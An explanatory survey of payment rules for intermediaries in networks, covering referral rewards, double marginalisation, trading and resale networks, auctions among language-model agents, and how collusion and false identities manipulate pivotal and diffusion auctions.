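Organisers often promise referral rewards before they know who will matter. In December 2009 DARPA, the US defence research agency, moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate all of them. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found them in under nine hours. It had promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on. However long the chain, these payments add up to less than $4,000 per balloon, so the team could not spend more than the prize on rewards.

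Suppose the team values a balloon at $4,000, a chain of two people leads to the person who finds it, and looking costs nothing. If no one else could have found the balloon, VCG would pay each of the three $4,000, or $12,000 in total, while the halving rule would pay them $3,500 in total. If a dozen other members had seen the same balloon, VCG would pay the three nothing, but the halving rule would still pay them $3,500. The halving rule pays everyone on the successful chain, pivotal or not, which wastes money when the chain was unnecessary. However, it lets people work out their reward without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

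*Fixed-price Diffusion Mechanism Design* (2019) describes a sale in which buyers on the path to the winner receive a share of the amount by which the price exceeds a base price, and the share halves with distance.

Jon Kleinberg and Prabhakar Raghavan had studied a related problem in 2005 under the name *query incentive networks*. Someone with a question offers their contacts a reward for the answer. A contact who doesn't know it can offer their own contacts a smaller reward and keep the difference if an answer comes back. Suppose one person in *n* knows the answer. If people can pass the question to more than two contacts on average, the reward needed for a good chance of an answer grows only like the logarithm of *n*. With fewer than two, it grows like a power of *n*, because each person on a long chain keeps a large part of the reward. Manuel Cebrian and colleagues proved in 2012 that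 this sharp difference disappears if people promise fixed percentages, as the balloon team did, instead of fixed sums.

### Critical agents on a chain of delegation

Kesari and Kesari (2026), in *AgentSociety*, apply payments for critical intermediaries to AI agents built on language models. The agents belong to different owners, and each knows only its neighbours. When a user sends a request, it goes through the following steps:

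1. Every agent that can do the task has one vote. It can keep the vote or pass it to a neighbour, along with any votes it has received.
2. Each agent reports its competence, its choice and its connections to a ledger, a shared program that adds up the votes.
3. The agent at the end of the chain with the most votes does the work. For a request with several tasks, the ledger looks for connected chains, one per task, with the most votes in total.
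4. The ledger pays the critical agents on the winning chain. An agent is critical if it would have won by keeping its vote.
5. The agents privately tell their neighbours how competent they are, to attract votes for later requests.

Kesari and Kesari prove that the critical agents for a task always follow one another directly on the chain. If their reported competences are c₁, c₂, …, cₘ, the first agent receives f(c₁) and each later agent *i* receives f(cᵢ) − f(cᵢ₋₁), where f is an increasing function. (The paper's main formula has the opposite sign, but its proofs and its total require this one.) The last agent also receives a fixed sum for doing the work. If f(c) = 100c and the reports are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the agents receive 60, 10 and 20, plus the fixed sum for the last. As under IDM, the intermediate terms cancel, so the user's total payment, here 90 plus the fixed sum, depends only on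 the competence of the agent that does the work and not on the length of the chain. The mechanism also penalizes agents that pass their vote to a less competent agent, declare connections that don't work or exaggerate their competence.

The main theorem states that an agent never does worse by passing its vote to a neighbour who has signalled higher competence than by keeping it, whatever the others do. An agent that delegates may report the neighbour's competence up to the signalled level, and a higher report raises the agent's payment. This guarantee is weaker than the truthfulness of earlier sections, because agents can understate their competence to their neighbours and the theorem takes the neighbours' signals as given.

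In the equilibrium Kesari and Kesari describe, agents reveal only as much as they need to win a neighbour's vote. Revealing more would let the neighbour report a higher competence and take a larger part of the payment. In one simulation, an agent that signalled a competence of 0.6 attracted two votes and earned nothing. At 0.7 it attracted four votes, won and earned 0.2. At 0.8 it attracted nine votes but earned only 0.1.

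Kesari and Kesari then let language models from 2024 and 2025 make these decisions, alongside simulated agents that always played the best response. The table shows how often each model's delegation decisions matched the best response.

| Model | Delegation choices that matched the best response |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% |
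| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81% |

The three weakest models earned nothing. The other three shared information with their neighbours but often revealed more than they needed to.

In a separate experiment on how well the system routes requests, Kesari and Kesari estimated each model's competence in each subject from 30% of the questions and tested the system on the rest. The table compares the system's share of correct answers with those of the best single model and an ideal router that always picks the best model for each subject. SWE-bench tests the ability to repair real software.

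| Test | AgentSociety | Best single model | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) | 77.5% | 75.7% | 78.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 (15 subjects) | 65.5% | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench, strong general models | 73.4% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| SWE-bench, weaker models with different strengths | 56.4% | 50.8% | 58.7% |
| Requests with four tasks each, 30 agents | 70.0% | 62.9% | 71.8% |

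The gain over the best single model is largest where the models differ most in their strengths. Kesari and Kesari left out the strongest models because these rank almost the same in every subject, so routing between them would gain little. The experiment does not compare the method with a central router that uses the same competence estimates, so it does not show whether the payments improve the routing or only make it possible among agents with different owners. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 10% of the questions instead of 30% to estimate competence lowered the score from 65.5% to 61.7%. Votes can also miss the best agent if it belongs to a small group with no connection to the agents for the next task.

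## Intermediaries who set their own prices

The rules so far rely on an organiser who collects reports and calculates what each intermediary should receive. Many markets have no organiser. A dealer adds a margin, a platform runs its own auction and keeps the difference, and each charges as much as the others will accept. Intermediaries can charge more when they are harder to bypass, so these markets often reward the same agents as a pivotal payment would. But the amounts differ, and the result is lost trades instead of a deficit.

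### Margins on top of margins

Suppose a seller has an object that costs nothing to supply, and the only buyer's value for it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Trade is always worthwhile and would create an average surplus of 1/2. If the seller deals directly with the buyer, its best price is 1/2, the reserve price in Myerson's auction.

Now suppose the seller can reach the buyer only through a dealer, who buys the object once the buyer has agreed to a price. If the seller charges the dealer *w*, the dealer sets the buyer's price *p* to maximise (p − w)(1 − p), which gives p = (1 + w)/2. The seller then earns w(1 − w)/2, which is greatest when *w* is 1/2, so the buyer faces a price of 3/4.

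| Who sets prices | Price to the buyer | Probability of trade | Seller earns | Dealer earns | Buyer gains | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | – | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Seller first, then dealer | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 9/32 |
| Seller and dealer at the same time | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 2/9 |

Economists call this *double marginalisation* and usually trace it to a 1950 paper by Joseph Spengler. When setting its margin, each price-setter ignores the sales the other loses as a result, so even their combined profit falls, from 1/4 to 3/16 when the seller moves first. Every further dealer in the chain halves the probability of trade again. Hinnosaar finds in *Price Setting on a Network* that repeated margins of this kind are the main distortion in supply networks and that strategic interactions magnify them.

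Under VCG, the object would always reach the buyer, who would pay nothing. But the trade needs both the seller and the dealer, so the organiser would owe each of them the buyer's full value, a total of 1 on average.

### Traders who cannot be bypassed

Competition between traders can bring prices much closer to pivotal payments. Blume, Easley and colleagues (2009), in *Trading networks with price-setting agents*, study markets in which buyers and sellers can trade only through certain traders. The traders set prices, and then the buyers and sellers respond. They find that every equilibrium is efficient and that, roughly, a trader can make a profit if and only if it has an "essential" connection in the network.

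Suppose everyone knows that trader T has a customer who values an object at 10, and trader U has one who values it at 8. U would pay up to 8, so T buys the object for 8 and resells it for 10. T's profit of 2 equals its VCG payment, because without T the best sale would be worth 8. If U could also sell to T's customer, T's profit and VCG payment would both be zero.

The two differ when a sale needs more than one trader. If T could reach its customer only through a third trader, VCG would pay each of them 2, because the extra value of 2 depends on both. If they set their own prices, they would have only that 2 to share.

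*Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2014) allows chains of any length. The intermediaries between a source and a destination post their prices simultaneously. The good takes the cheapest path, provided that the path's total price does not exceed the good's value, which everybody knows. In equilibrium, the intermediaries together take the whole value or nothing, or they ask for so much that no trade occurs. A total price between zero and the full value cannot be an equilibrium. If one path is cheapest, any intermediary on it can charge slightly more, and if several paths tie, an intermediary can gain by undercutting the others.

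If some trader is critical, meaning that every path passes through it, the intermediaries take the full value whenever trade occurs. But the critical trader need not get any of it, because it might charge nothing while the others charge a lot. Traders who are not critical can also profit if their rivals coordinate badly. Suppose two rival paths have two traders each, so that VCG would pay all four nothing. If both traders on the first path ask for the full value, the traders on the second can charge half the value each. Neither trader on the first path can win the trade back by cutting its own price, because its partner still charges the full value.

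### Critical traders in the laboratory

To see which equilibrium people reach, Choi and colleagues ran an experiment with 156 students at University College London in 2012. Each session had 60 rounds, and a computer reshuffled the groups and positions after every round. The computer picked two points of a network as the source and destination of a trade worth 100 tokens, and the people between them posted prices from 0 to 100 tokens. Some groups played on rings of 4, 6 or 10 traders, where the good can always travel in either direction. Others played on a ring of six hubs, each with two outlying points. A hub is critical for any trade that starts or ends at one of its outlying points.

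Trade took place in every round on the plain rings and in about 95% of rounds on the network with hubs. The table compares what the intermediaries received in the last 20 rounds with what VCG would pay them if their costs were zero.

| Intermediaries between source and destination | Total VCG payment | Average total they took |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival paths on a plain ring | 0 | 5 to 20 |
| One critical trader alone | 100 | 99 |
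| Two critical traders in a line | 200 | 96, split about equally |
| One or two critical traders, with rival paths for part of the way | 100 each to the critical traders | 62 to 83 |

In the last case, the critical traders received 67% to 80% of the total, although the path had at least as many other traders. When one critical trader was followed by two rival paths, one with a single trader and the other with three, the critical trader charged about 50 on average. The single trader on the short path charged about 24, and the three on the long path about 8 each, so the two routes cost almost the same. People coordinated on outcomes close to those that pivotal payments would suggest, except that two critical traders had to share one surplus.

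The results differ when traders do not know the value of the trade. In 2013 Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 298 students at the University of Essex, drawing the value at random from 1 to 100 in each round. In theory, each of *n* critical traders in a line should charge 100/(n + 1), so a longer line means lower individual prices but a higher total.

| Traders in the line | Predicted price of each | Average price of each | Predicted frequency of trade | Observed frequency of trade |
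|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 32 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 33 | 22 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 20 | 17 | 20% | 36% |
| 6 | 14 | 13 | 14% | 25% |

People charged less than the theory predicts, which moderate risk aversion would explain. Their position in the line did not significantly affect their price. In networks with both critical traders and rival paths, the critical traders usually charged about the same as other traders on the shorter path. Criticality alone therefore gave them less of an advantage than when the value was known.

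Location may matter even less in large networks. *Trading in Complex Networks* reports experiments in which a person's location was not an important factor in the price they charged. Prices were higher and trade less efficient in small-world networks than in random ones.

People may also build links to avoid depending on a critical trader. In *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2023) let groups of 10, 50 and 100 people form their own networks. When only traders who lay on every path earned money, stable networks contained interconnected cycles, which offer ways around individual traders, and earnings stayed fairly equal. Their working paper (2022) compares this with a rule that also rewards traders who lie on only some paths. That rule produced hubs with a very large share of the links, and inequality rose steeply with group size. Routes were shorter than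 under the first rule, where they lengthened as the group grew.

### Bargaining and resale

Goods often move through a series of separate deals, in which an intermediary must own the object before reselling it. Manea (2014), in *Intermediation in Networks*, studies a network in which the current owner chooses a neighbour to bargain with. The owner proposes the price with probability *p*, and otherwise the neighbour does. If they fail to agree, the owner can choose again. Everyone knows all the costs and the final buyers' values.

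Let an agent's *resale value* be what it expects to gain from owning the object. For patient agents, Manea proves that an owner with a transaction cost *c* has a resale value equal to the largest of

- *p* × (the highest resale value among its neighbours − *c*);
- the second-highest resale value among its neighbours − *c*;
- zero.

The first amount is what the owner gets by bargaining with its best neighbour alone, and the second is what it can get by making its two best neighbours compete. A buyer's resale value is its value for the object.

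Suppose *p* is 1/2, costs are zero, and the object must pass from the seller through A and then B to a buyer who values it at 1. The resale values are 1/2 for B, 1/4 for A and 1/8 for the seller. A therefore buys at 1/8 and resells to B at 1/4, and B resells at 1/2. A earns 1/8 and B earns 1/4, although both are critical. If the seller could choose between two copies of A, the seller's share would rise to 1/4 and neither copy would earn anything.

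When costs are zero, a critical intermediary earns a share 1 − *p* of its resale value, since nobody upstream can go around it. An intermediary can also earn money without being critical. Suppose X can resell to either of two buyers who value the object at 1, while Y can reach only one of them. X can make the buyers compete, so its resale value is 1 and Y's is 1/2. If the seller knows both X and Y, the formula gives the seller 1/2. X buys at 1/2 and resells at 1, for a profit of 1/2. VCG would pay X nothing, because the object could have reached a buyer who values it at 1 through Y.

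Manea generalises this by sorting the agents into layers according to how much competition there is for the object further down. An intermediary earns a significant profit only if it gives an owner access to a lower layer, as X does here. The seller's profit depends on how many layers the object has to cross, not on how many intermediaries it passes through. A seller far from any buyer can still do well if each owner along the way has two good neighbours.

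Intermediaries' profits can also stop a worthwhile trade. In the chain through A and B, suppose the seller must spend 0.30 to produce the object. A would pay at most 0.25 for it, so the seller doesn't produce it, although the buyer values it at 1. If B bore the 0.30 cost instead, the resale values would be 0.35 for B, 0.175 for A and 0.0875 for the seller, and the trade would go ahead. Manea proves that shifting costs downstream never hurts the seller, and infers that a retail sales tax is more efficient than a value-added tax.

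Condorelli, Galeotti and Renou (2017), in *Bilateral Trading in Networks*, study resale when traders have private values. In an earlier version by Condorelli and Galeotti, the owner either consumes the object or makes one connected trader a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Some traders profit by buying only to resell, and they are not necessarily the ones with the most connections. Prices tend to fall from one sale to the next. The route through the profitable intermediaries is not necessarily the one most likely to bring the object to someone who values it highly.

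The loss can disappear in large markets. Condorelli, Galeotti and Renou, in *On the Efficiency of Large Resale Networks*, find that very large resale networks allocate the object efficiently if traders lose almost nothing by waiting, even when each trader has few contacts. For one class of randomly generated trees, the only exception is a chain of monopolists, where each owner has a single trader to sell to.

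### Hiring someone to design the mechanism

An intermediary may run an auction instead of quoting a price. Bai, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer*, consider a client who needs a task done and can find workers only through a platform. The client promises the platform a payment that depends on the result. The platform then designs a mechanism for choosing and paying a worker, and keeps the rest.

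In their example, the task succeeds half the time and success is worth 4, so hiring a worker is worth 2 to the client on average. Two workers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the client gives the platform a share *α* of the reward, the platform does best by running a second-price reverse auction with a maximum price of *α*. The client then gains

2(1 − α)(1 − (1 − α)²)

on average, where the last factor is the probability that at least one worker's cost is below *α*. The best share is about 0.42, which gives the client 0.77. A worker does the task only two thirds of the time, although hiring is always worthwhile. With direct access to the workers, the client would always hire one and gain 1.33.

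Bai and colleagues call the ratio between these two gains, here 1.73, the *price of double marginalisation*. They derive bounds for equally good workers whose costs come from the same distribution. If very high gains from hiring are sufficiently rare (formally, a monotone hazard rate), the worst possible ratio lies between 2.72 and 3.03, and it approaches 1 as the number of workers grows. Under a weaker condition, the ratio can grow logarithmically with the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible gain from hiring. When all workers are equally good, the client does as well with a simple share of the reward as with a more complicated contract.

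A client with more control can do better. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, let the principal limit the menus of contracts that its delegate may offer, although it cannot talk to the final customer itself. They prove that the principal can achieve exactly what it could achieve with a central mechanism that meets two conditions:

1. For the delegate, honesty is an equilibrium, and taking part is worthwhile on average.
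2. For the customer, honesty is a dominant strategy, and taking part never leads to a loss.

The customer's condition is stricter because the menu may reveal what the delegate knows, and the customer must still want to choose as planned.

Often this costs the principal nothing. Suppose a dealer could use the object itself, and the dealer's and the consumer's values are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller who could auction the object to both would earn 5/12 on average. Thereze and Vaidya show that the seller can earn as much through the dealer by controlling the resale price and buying back unsold goods. In this example, the seller can let the dealer choose a resale price *r* of at least 1/2, charge the dealer r − (r² − 1/4)/2, and offer to buy the object back for 1/2 if it doesn't sell.

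A dealer who values the object at 0.70 then does best to offer it at 0.70 and keep it if the consumer refuses. This dealer pays the seller 0.58. A dealer whose value is below 1/2 offers the object at 1/2, returns it if the consumer refuses, and breaks even. Without the buyback, such a dealer would not take the object. The seller and the consumer are better off under these controls than when the dealer is left free, and the dealer is worse off.

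In other settings, delegation always does harm. When two partners own a business and want it to go to whoever values it more, a central mechanism can achieve this without a subsidy if their shares are similar enough. Thereze and Vaidya prove that no split of ownership makes this possible if one partner has to make the offer to the other.

### An auction behind a single intermediary

An intermediary who controls which bids reach a seller can remove the competition that an auction depends on. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, motivated by blockchain auctions and platforms for AI agents. In its model, the intermediary sells one bidder the exclusive right to decide which bids the seller sees.

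If the seller runs a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.50, the holder of this right submits one bid and pays 0.50, even if the others would have bid more. Liu and colleagues prove that any auction without randomness likewise becomes a fixed price, the lowest that someone controlling all the bids could pay. Adding randomness doesn't help the seller.

Given the seller's price p₀, the intermediary does best by running Myerson's auction for the right to buy at that price. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder needs a value of at least (1 + p₀)/2 to win. With one bidder, this gives the prices in the first example, 1/2 for the seller and 3/4 for the dealer. With two bidders, the seller does best by charging about 0.54. The seller then earns 0.22 on average, and the intermediary earns 0.10. If the bidders bid directly to the seller, it would earn 0.42.

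The seller's worst-case revenue depends on how rare high values are. If the bidders' values come from the same distribution with a monotone hazard rate, the seller can secure at least 23% of what it would earn without the intermediary. But if there is a single bidder whose value is at least *x* with probability 1/x^1.1, up to a very large maximum, the intermediary adds a markup of ten times the seller's price. The seller then gets at most 7% of what it could have earned alone, and the intermediary gets about 72%.

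These results assume that the seller commits to its mechanism first. With one bidder, the seller and the intermediary swap roles if the intermediary commits first. If they choose at the same time, both can do far worse than if either had committed first, because each adds a high margin without allowing for the other's. And if everyone knows the bidder's value, any division of it between the seller and the intermediary is an equilibrium.

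### Resale chains of AI agents

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, use resale to organise AI agents built on language models. An agent buys a partly finished task in an auction, does one step of the work, and auctions the result to the next agent. The agent that completes the task collects the final reward. The purchase prices pass part of that reward back to the agents who did the earlier steps.

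Under the second-price rule, bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy in each auction, but the buyer pays only the second-highest bid. If the previous agent is to receive the full value of its work, which is the highest bid, the platform has to cover the difference. Earlier work avoided this by assuming that every agent has an exact clone, so the top two bids are always equal. But the winner then earns nothing and has no reason to take part.

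Gemp and colleagues compare three payment rules.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Previous agent receives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | The platform pays the difference |
| Second-price without a subsidy | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Passes back too little when competition is weak |
| First-price | Its own bid | Highest bid | Agents must learn to bid below their valuations |

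They tested the rules on a simulated translation task with a reward of $1, in which each agent could translate between one pair of languages. With only one agent per pair, an intermediate translation often had only one possible buyer. Under the second-price rule, that buyer paid nothing, and at one point the platform had to contribute $0.88. Under the other two rules, the price fell to almost nothing. Agents further up the chain could not cover their costs and left, which gave other agents a monopoly in turn, until the whole market failed.

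When several agents with slightly different costs competed for each step, the market recovered without subsidies and found the cheapest route, which cost $0.04. The best agent could bid below its valuation and still win, so it kept a profit. That profit comes from being better than the runner-up, which is also what a pivotal payment rewards. Only two of the four methods for learning how to bid worked reliably with two agents per step, but all four worked with four agents per step.

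Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their tests with real language models. The table compares their markets, whose agents all ran on the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a single model that planned all the steps itself. Costs are in US cents per task, and the market's costs include a central model that rates each agent's relevance.

| Task | Measure | Market | Small model alone | Larger model alone |
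|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching news questions | Success | 73.4% | 48.4% | 78.8% |
| | Cost | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Success | 85.0% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| | Cost | 0.34 | 0.04 | 1.68 |

On the news questions, the market performed nearly as well as the larger model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it was no more accurate than the small model alone and cost about eight times as much, mostly because of the central model. With a different learning method, the market's success rate on the news questions was only 40%.

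The agents in these markets looked only one sale ahead, and the platform supplied their competitors. In an open market, an owner who added a clone of its own agent would reduce its own profit, so the rivals needed to keep the chain working have to come from other owners. Gemp and colleagues leave open how well such markets would withstand collusion and malicious bidding.

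## False identities and collusion

Proofs of truthfulness hold everybody else's reports fixed, so they cover one agent who misreports under one name, but not agents who coordinate their reports or one agent who takes part under several names. A pivotal payment depends on what would happen without the agent, which an accomplice or an invented participant can change.

### Colluding against the pivotal rule

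In the earlier road example, the residents' net values are 50, −30 and −10, so they build the road and the first resident pays 40. If the second and third each claim a loss of 60, the total falls to −70 and the road isn't built. With only one of them removed, the total would still be negative, at −10, so neither is pivotal or pays anything. If only the third resident had claimed a loss of 60, they would have paid 20 to avoid a loss of 10.

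The plan requires the two colluders to trust each other and to guess the other reports well. If the second resident reports honestly after all, the road is still not built, but the third pays the 20. Green and Laffont (1979) point out in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that colluders may also misjudge the other reports. If the first resident had valued the road at 90, the two would still have stopped it, but each would have been pivotal and paid 30.

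No choice of the term hᵢ in the Groves scheme solves the problem. Green and Laffont, building on a 1976 result by Bennett and Conn, proved that no efficient and truthful rule can resist collusion by groups of any given size if the members can share their gains. An organiser who knows which agents belong together can treat each group as a single agent, but organisers usually don't know this.

The gains from collusion shrink as the population grows. Green and Laffont studied voters whose values follow a bell curve around zero. In a large population, a group of *n* does best if each member reports about *n* times the group's average value. The probability that any group smaller than the sixth root of the population (10 for a million voters) can gain more than a given amount per member tends to zero. Green and Laffont expect larger groups to have trouble keeping their members in line and to give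 themselves away by exaggerating so much.

Side payments make collusion easier, because only one of the two parties has to lie. In the road example, the first resident could pay the second 10 to report a loss of 10 instead of 30. The road would still go ahead, the first resident's payment would fall from 40 to 20, and each would be better off by 10.

*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) asks which rules, efficient or not, prevent bribes between agents. If the list of outcomes is finite and any possible valuation can change gradually into any other, then under such a rule one agent's report can never affect another agent's gain. If valuations can also vary enough, the rule must ignore the reports. With a continuous range of outcomes, a rule can use the reports and still prevent bribes. Suppose an odd number of people share a room, and each degree away from their ideal temperature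 bothers them all equally. Setting the thermostat to the median ideal is then safe from bribes. If the thermostat has only whole degrees, the person with the median ideal may be almost indifferent between two settings, so a small bribe can change the result.

Schummer's result also applies to clock auctions, which protect against collusion by a group only if its members cannot pay one another. In the earlier tender, contractor A could pay B to leave at the start, and C's exit would then set A's price at 70 instead of 55.

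*Collusive Dominant-Strategy Truthfulness* avoids these impossibility results by having players report their coalition as well as their value. In its auction of a single good in limited supply, every coalition does best when its members report both honestly.

Collusion can also reduce the total value in a VCG sale. Suppose a seller has two identical prints. Two colluding bidders value a print at 10 and 6, and an outsider values one at 5. If everyone bids honestly, the colluders win both prints for 5 each and gain 6 in total. If the second colluder bids nothing, the first colluder and the outsider each get a print for free, and the colluders' total gain rises to 10. The seller's revenue falls from 10 to 0 and the total value from 16 to 15. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proves that colluders in such sales bid either their real value or zero and never win more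 items than they would by bidding honestly. It finds that the harm is substantial only when the coalition is large.

### One bidder under several names

Collusion requires a partner, but a single bidder can create a false identity by opening a second email account. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two goods. One bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival offers 12 for the pair and nothing for either good alone.

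| How the first bidder takes part | Payment for each good | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| One name, bidding 14 for both | – | 12 |
| Two names, each bidding 7 for one good | 12 − 7 = 5 | 10 |
| Two names, each bidding 12 for one good | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |

In the last row, as in the residents' plan, each name makes the other non-pivotal. A bidder who values the goods at 1 each could use this strategy to take them from a rival who values them at 12.

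VCG is safe from false names if each bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. The same condition puts VCG payments in the core. It holds, for example, if all the goods are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In the example, the condition fails because the rival wants both goods or neither. It must hold for the reported values as well as the real ones, so if one bidder's false report breaks the condition, false names can become profitable for another.

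Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no efficient auction of several goods can rule out gains from bidding under false names.

1. One bidder offers 7 for the first good, another offers 7 for the second, and a rival offers 9 for the pair. An efficient rule sells to the first two. Either of them would still win with a value just above 2, and would then pay no more than that. An honest bid of 7 must therefore cost no more than about 2 either, or the bidder would claim the lower value.
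2. Now a single bidder values each good at 7. Under two names, this bidder could recreate the first case and pay about 4 in total. To remove the temptation, the rule must charge about 4 or less under one name.
3. Finally, a single bidder values each good at 4. Their total of 8 is less than 9, so an efficient rule sells to the rival. But by claiming 7 for each good, the bidder gets both for about 4 and gains about 4.

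### Splitting a link

Sellers on a path can use the same trick. In the earlier example, three links that cost 1 each compete with a direct link that costs 10, and each of the three receives 8. If the owner of one link presents it as two links that cost 0.50 each, each half receives 10 − 2.50 = 7.50, and the owner gets 15. Each additional invented link adds 7.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the core-selecting path prices, note that an owner of all three links could also hide their common ownership and receive 24 instead of 10.

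*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies both kinds of manipulation. Splitting a link works on a path because the buyer may not know how many steps the path has. It does not work for a spanning tree, where an extra point in the middle of a link would be another point to connect. Du and colleagues had already shown that no efficient path auction is safe from false identities if owners can have several links.

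Iwasaki and colleagues therefore penalise long paths. Their buyer doubles a path's total bid for every link after the first, picks the path with the lowest result and pays each winner its threshold. Suppose the direct link costs 40 and each link on a three-link path bids 1. The three-link path counts as 3 × 4 = 12 and wins, and each of its links receives 8. If one link poses as two, each bidding 0.50, the buyer multiplies the path's total by eight instead of four. Each half then receives 2.50, so the owner gets 5 instead of 8.

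The protection is expensive. If the direct link costs 10, the buyer takes it and pays 12, although the path costs only 3. With *n* links in the network, the buyer can pay on the order of 2ⁿ times the first-price benchmark, and Iwasaki and colleagues prove that no rule safe from false names can do much better in the worst case. The rule also assumes that each agent owns one link. For agents who own several, Iwasaki and colleagues propose another rule that adds fixed penalties. Under it, the buyer never pays more than a reserve set in advance, but sometimes buys nothing.

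### The core-selecting reply

Zhang and colleagues prove that core-selecting path auctions are the only efficient ones in which no owner can use false names to earn more than its VCG payment under one name. In the example with the direct link at 10, the buyer pays at most 10 for the whole path. The owner who splits a link therefore cannot get more than 8, however many names it uses.

Owners can still gain by splitting despite that cap. Under the prices closest to VCG, each of the three links receives 3.33. If one owner poses as two, each half receives 2.25, for a total of 4.50, and the other links receive 2.75 each. Core prices also give owners a reason to misreport their costs, as an earlier section explained.

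Core prices stop only some kinds of collusion. For example, a winner can still pay a rival to stay away. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) says that no auction can be expected to resist every group, and tries to prevent collusion only among bidders who would lose if they bid honestly. In the earlier licence example, X offers 2 for a pair of licences. If Y and Z each valued one licence at 0.50, they could each bid 2, win, and pay nothing under VCG. Under a core-selecting rule they would pay at least 2 in total, more than the 1 that the licences are worth to them.

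VCG avoids these problems in some markets, for example when suppliers' costs per unit rise with output and the constraints resemble a matroid. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) notes that power grid constraints generally lack this structure.

### Invented invitees

A diffusion auction is open to the same abuse because it pays buyers for bringing in people the seller doesn't know. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* that both VCG and IDM reward people who create fake identities, which computer scientists call *Sybil identities*.

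In the earlier network, the seller knows A (who values the object at 3) and D (4), A knows E (5) and B (6), and B knows C (9). Suppose A invents an acquaintance who bids 8.90. The best bid without B rises from 5 to 8.90, and so does A's resale price. The table compares this outcome with that of the *Sybil tax mechanism*, which Chen and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| | IDM, everybody honest | IDM, A invents a bid of 8.90 | Sybil tax, everybody honest |
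|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | B | C | B |
| Winner pays | 5 | 8.90 | 5 |
| A receives | 1 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Seller keeps | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A risks paying 4 for an object worth 3 to it if the invented bid is higher than C's. Under VCG there is no such risk. A can place an invented person, who bids nothing, between itself and its acquaintances, and VCG pays A and the invented person 5 each for being critical.

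Rules that reward buyers for the number of people they bring in have the same weakness. In the earlier example of the network-based redistribution mechanism, the first member of a group of 4 receives 4/16 of 10, or 2.50. If that person invented four more members, they would receive 8/20 of 10, or 4.

An invented person can hear of the sale only through the person who invented them. The seller's own acquaintances are therefore real, and so is anybody whom two real people can reach by separate routes. The seller could run IDM on only these people, but Chen and colleagues show that this isn't truthful. In their example, a buyer who should pay 9 stops inviting a rival. The rival then has only one route to the sale, so the seller ignores them as a possible fake, and the price falls to 7.

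The Sybil tax mechanism keeps every buyer in the auction but ignores suspicious bids when it calculates what a buyer receives for passing the object on. The next buyer still pays the full price, and the seller keeps the difference as a tax. In the example, B and E could be false identities created by A, so A's resale price is D's bid of 4, the same as the price A paid. If the seller knew from another source that E was real, E's bid would count and A would receive 1, as under IDM.

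Without such outside knowledge, only the winner ever gains, so buyers have little reason to invite others. The *Sybil cluster mechanism* addresses this by grouping each person who is certainly real with any identities they might have invented. It picks at random one shortest route from the seller to each group, deletes the other links between groups, and applies the tax rule. Some intermediaries then become critical for people who are certainly real, and earn a reward. In one example, the winner pays 29 under both mechanisms. The seller keeps all of it under the tax mechanism, but under one possible draw of the cluster mechanism, two intermediaries receive 2 and 5 and the seller keeps 22.

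Both mechanisms always do at least as well as a second-price auction among the seller's acquaintances, in revenue and in the winner's value. The tax mechanism also never earns less than IDM, but its winner never values the object more than IDM's winner does. In simulations with 100 buyers, the winner's value under both mechanisms was close to the highest value, especially in dense networks. The simulations assumed that buyers would be honest under IDM and VCG too.

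A Sybil-proof auction is also truthful, so if it uses no randomness and never runs a deficit, the winner's value can in the worst case be an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest. Chen and colleagues also prove that for every such auction there is another that does better by an arbitrarily large factor on some network, and that the same is true of revenue.

### What a lottery recovers

The 2026 lottery of Zhang and colleagues, which sells slices of the probability of winning to buyers arranged in a line, avoids the first of these results. In the earlier line of four buyers with values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the first buyer expects to gain 0.52. If that buyer invents a second identity that bids 0.9, it buys slices from itself that later buyers would have paid more for, and its expected gain falls to about 0.28.

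On other networks, the order of the line must not depend on how many people a buyer invites. Ordering buyers by their distance from the seller and breaking ties at random meets this requirement. Zhang and colleagues note that giving well-connected buyers a better chance of an early place would encourage invitations but also reward buyers for inventing identities.

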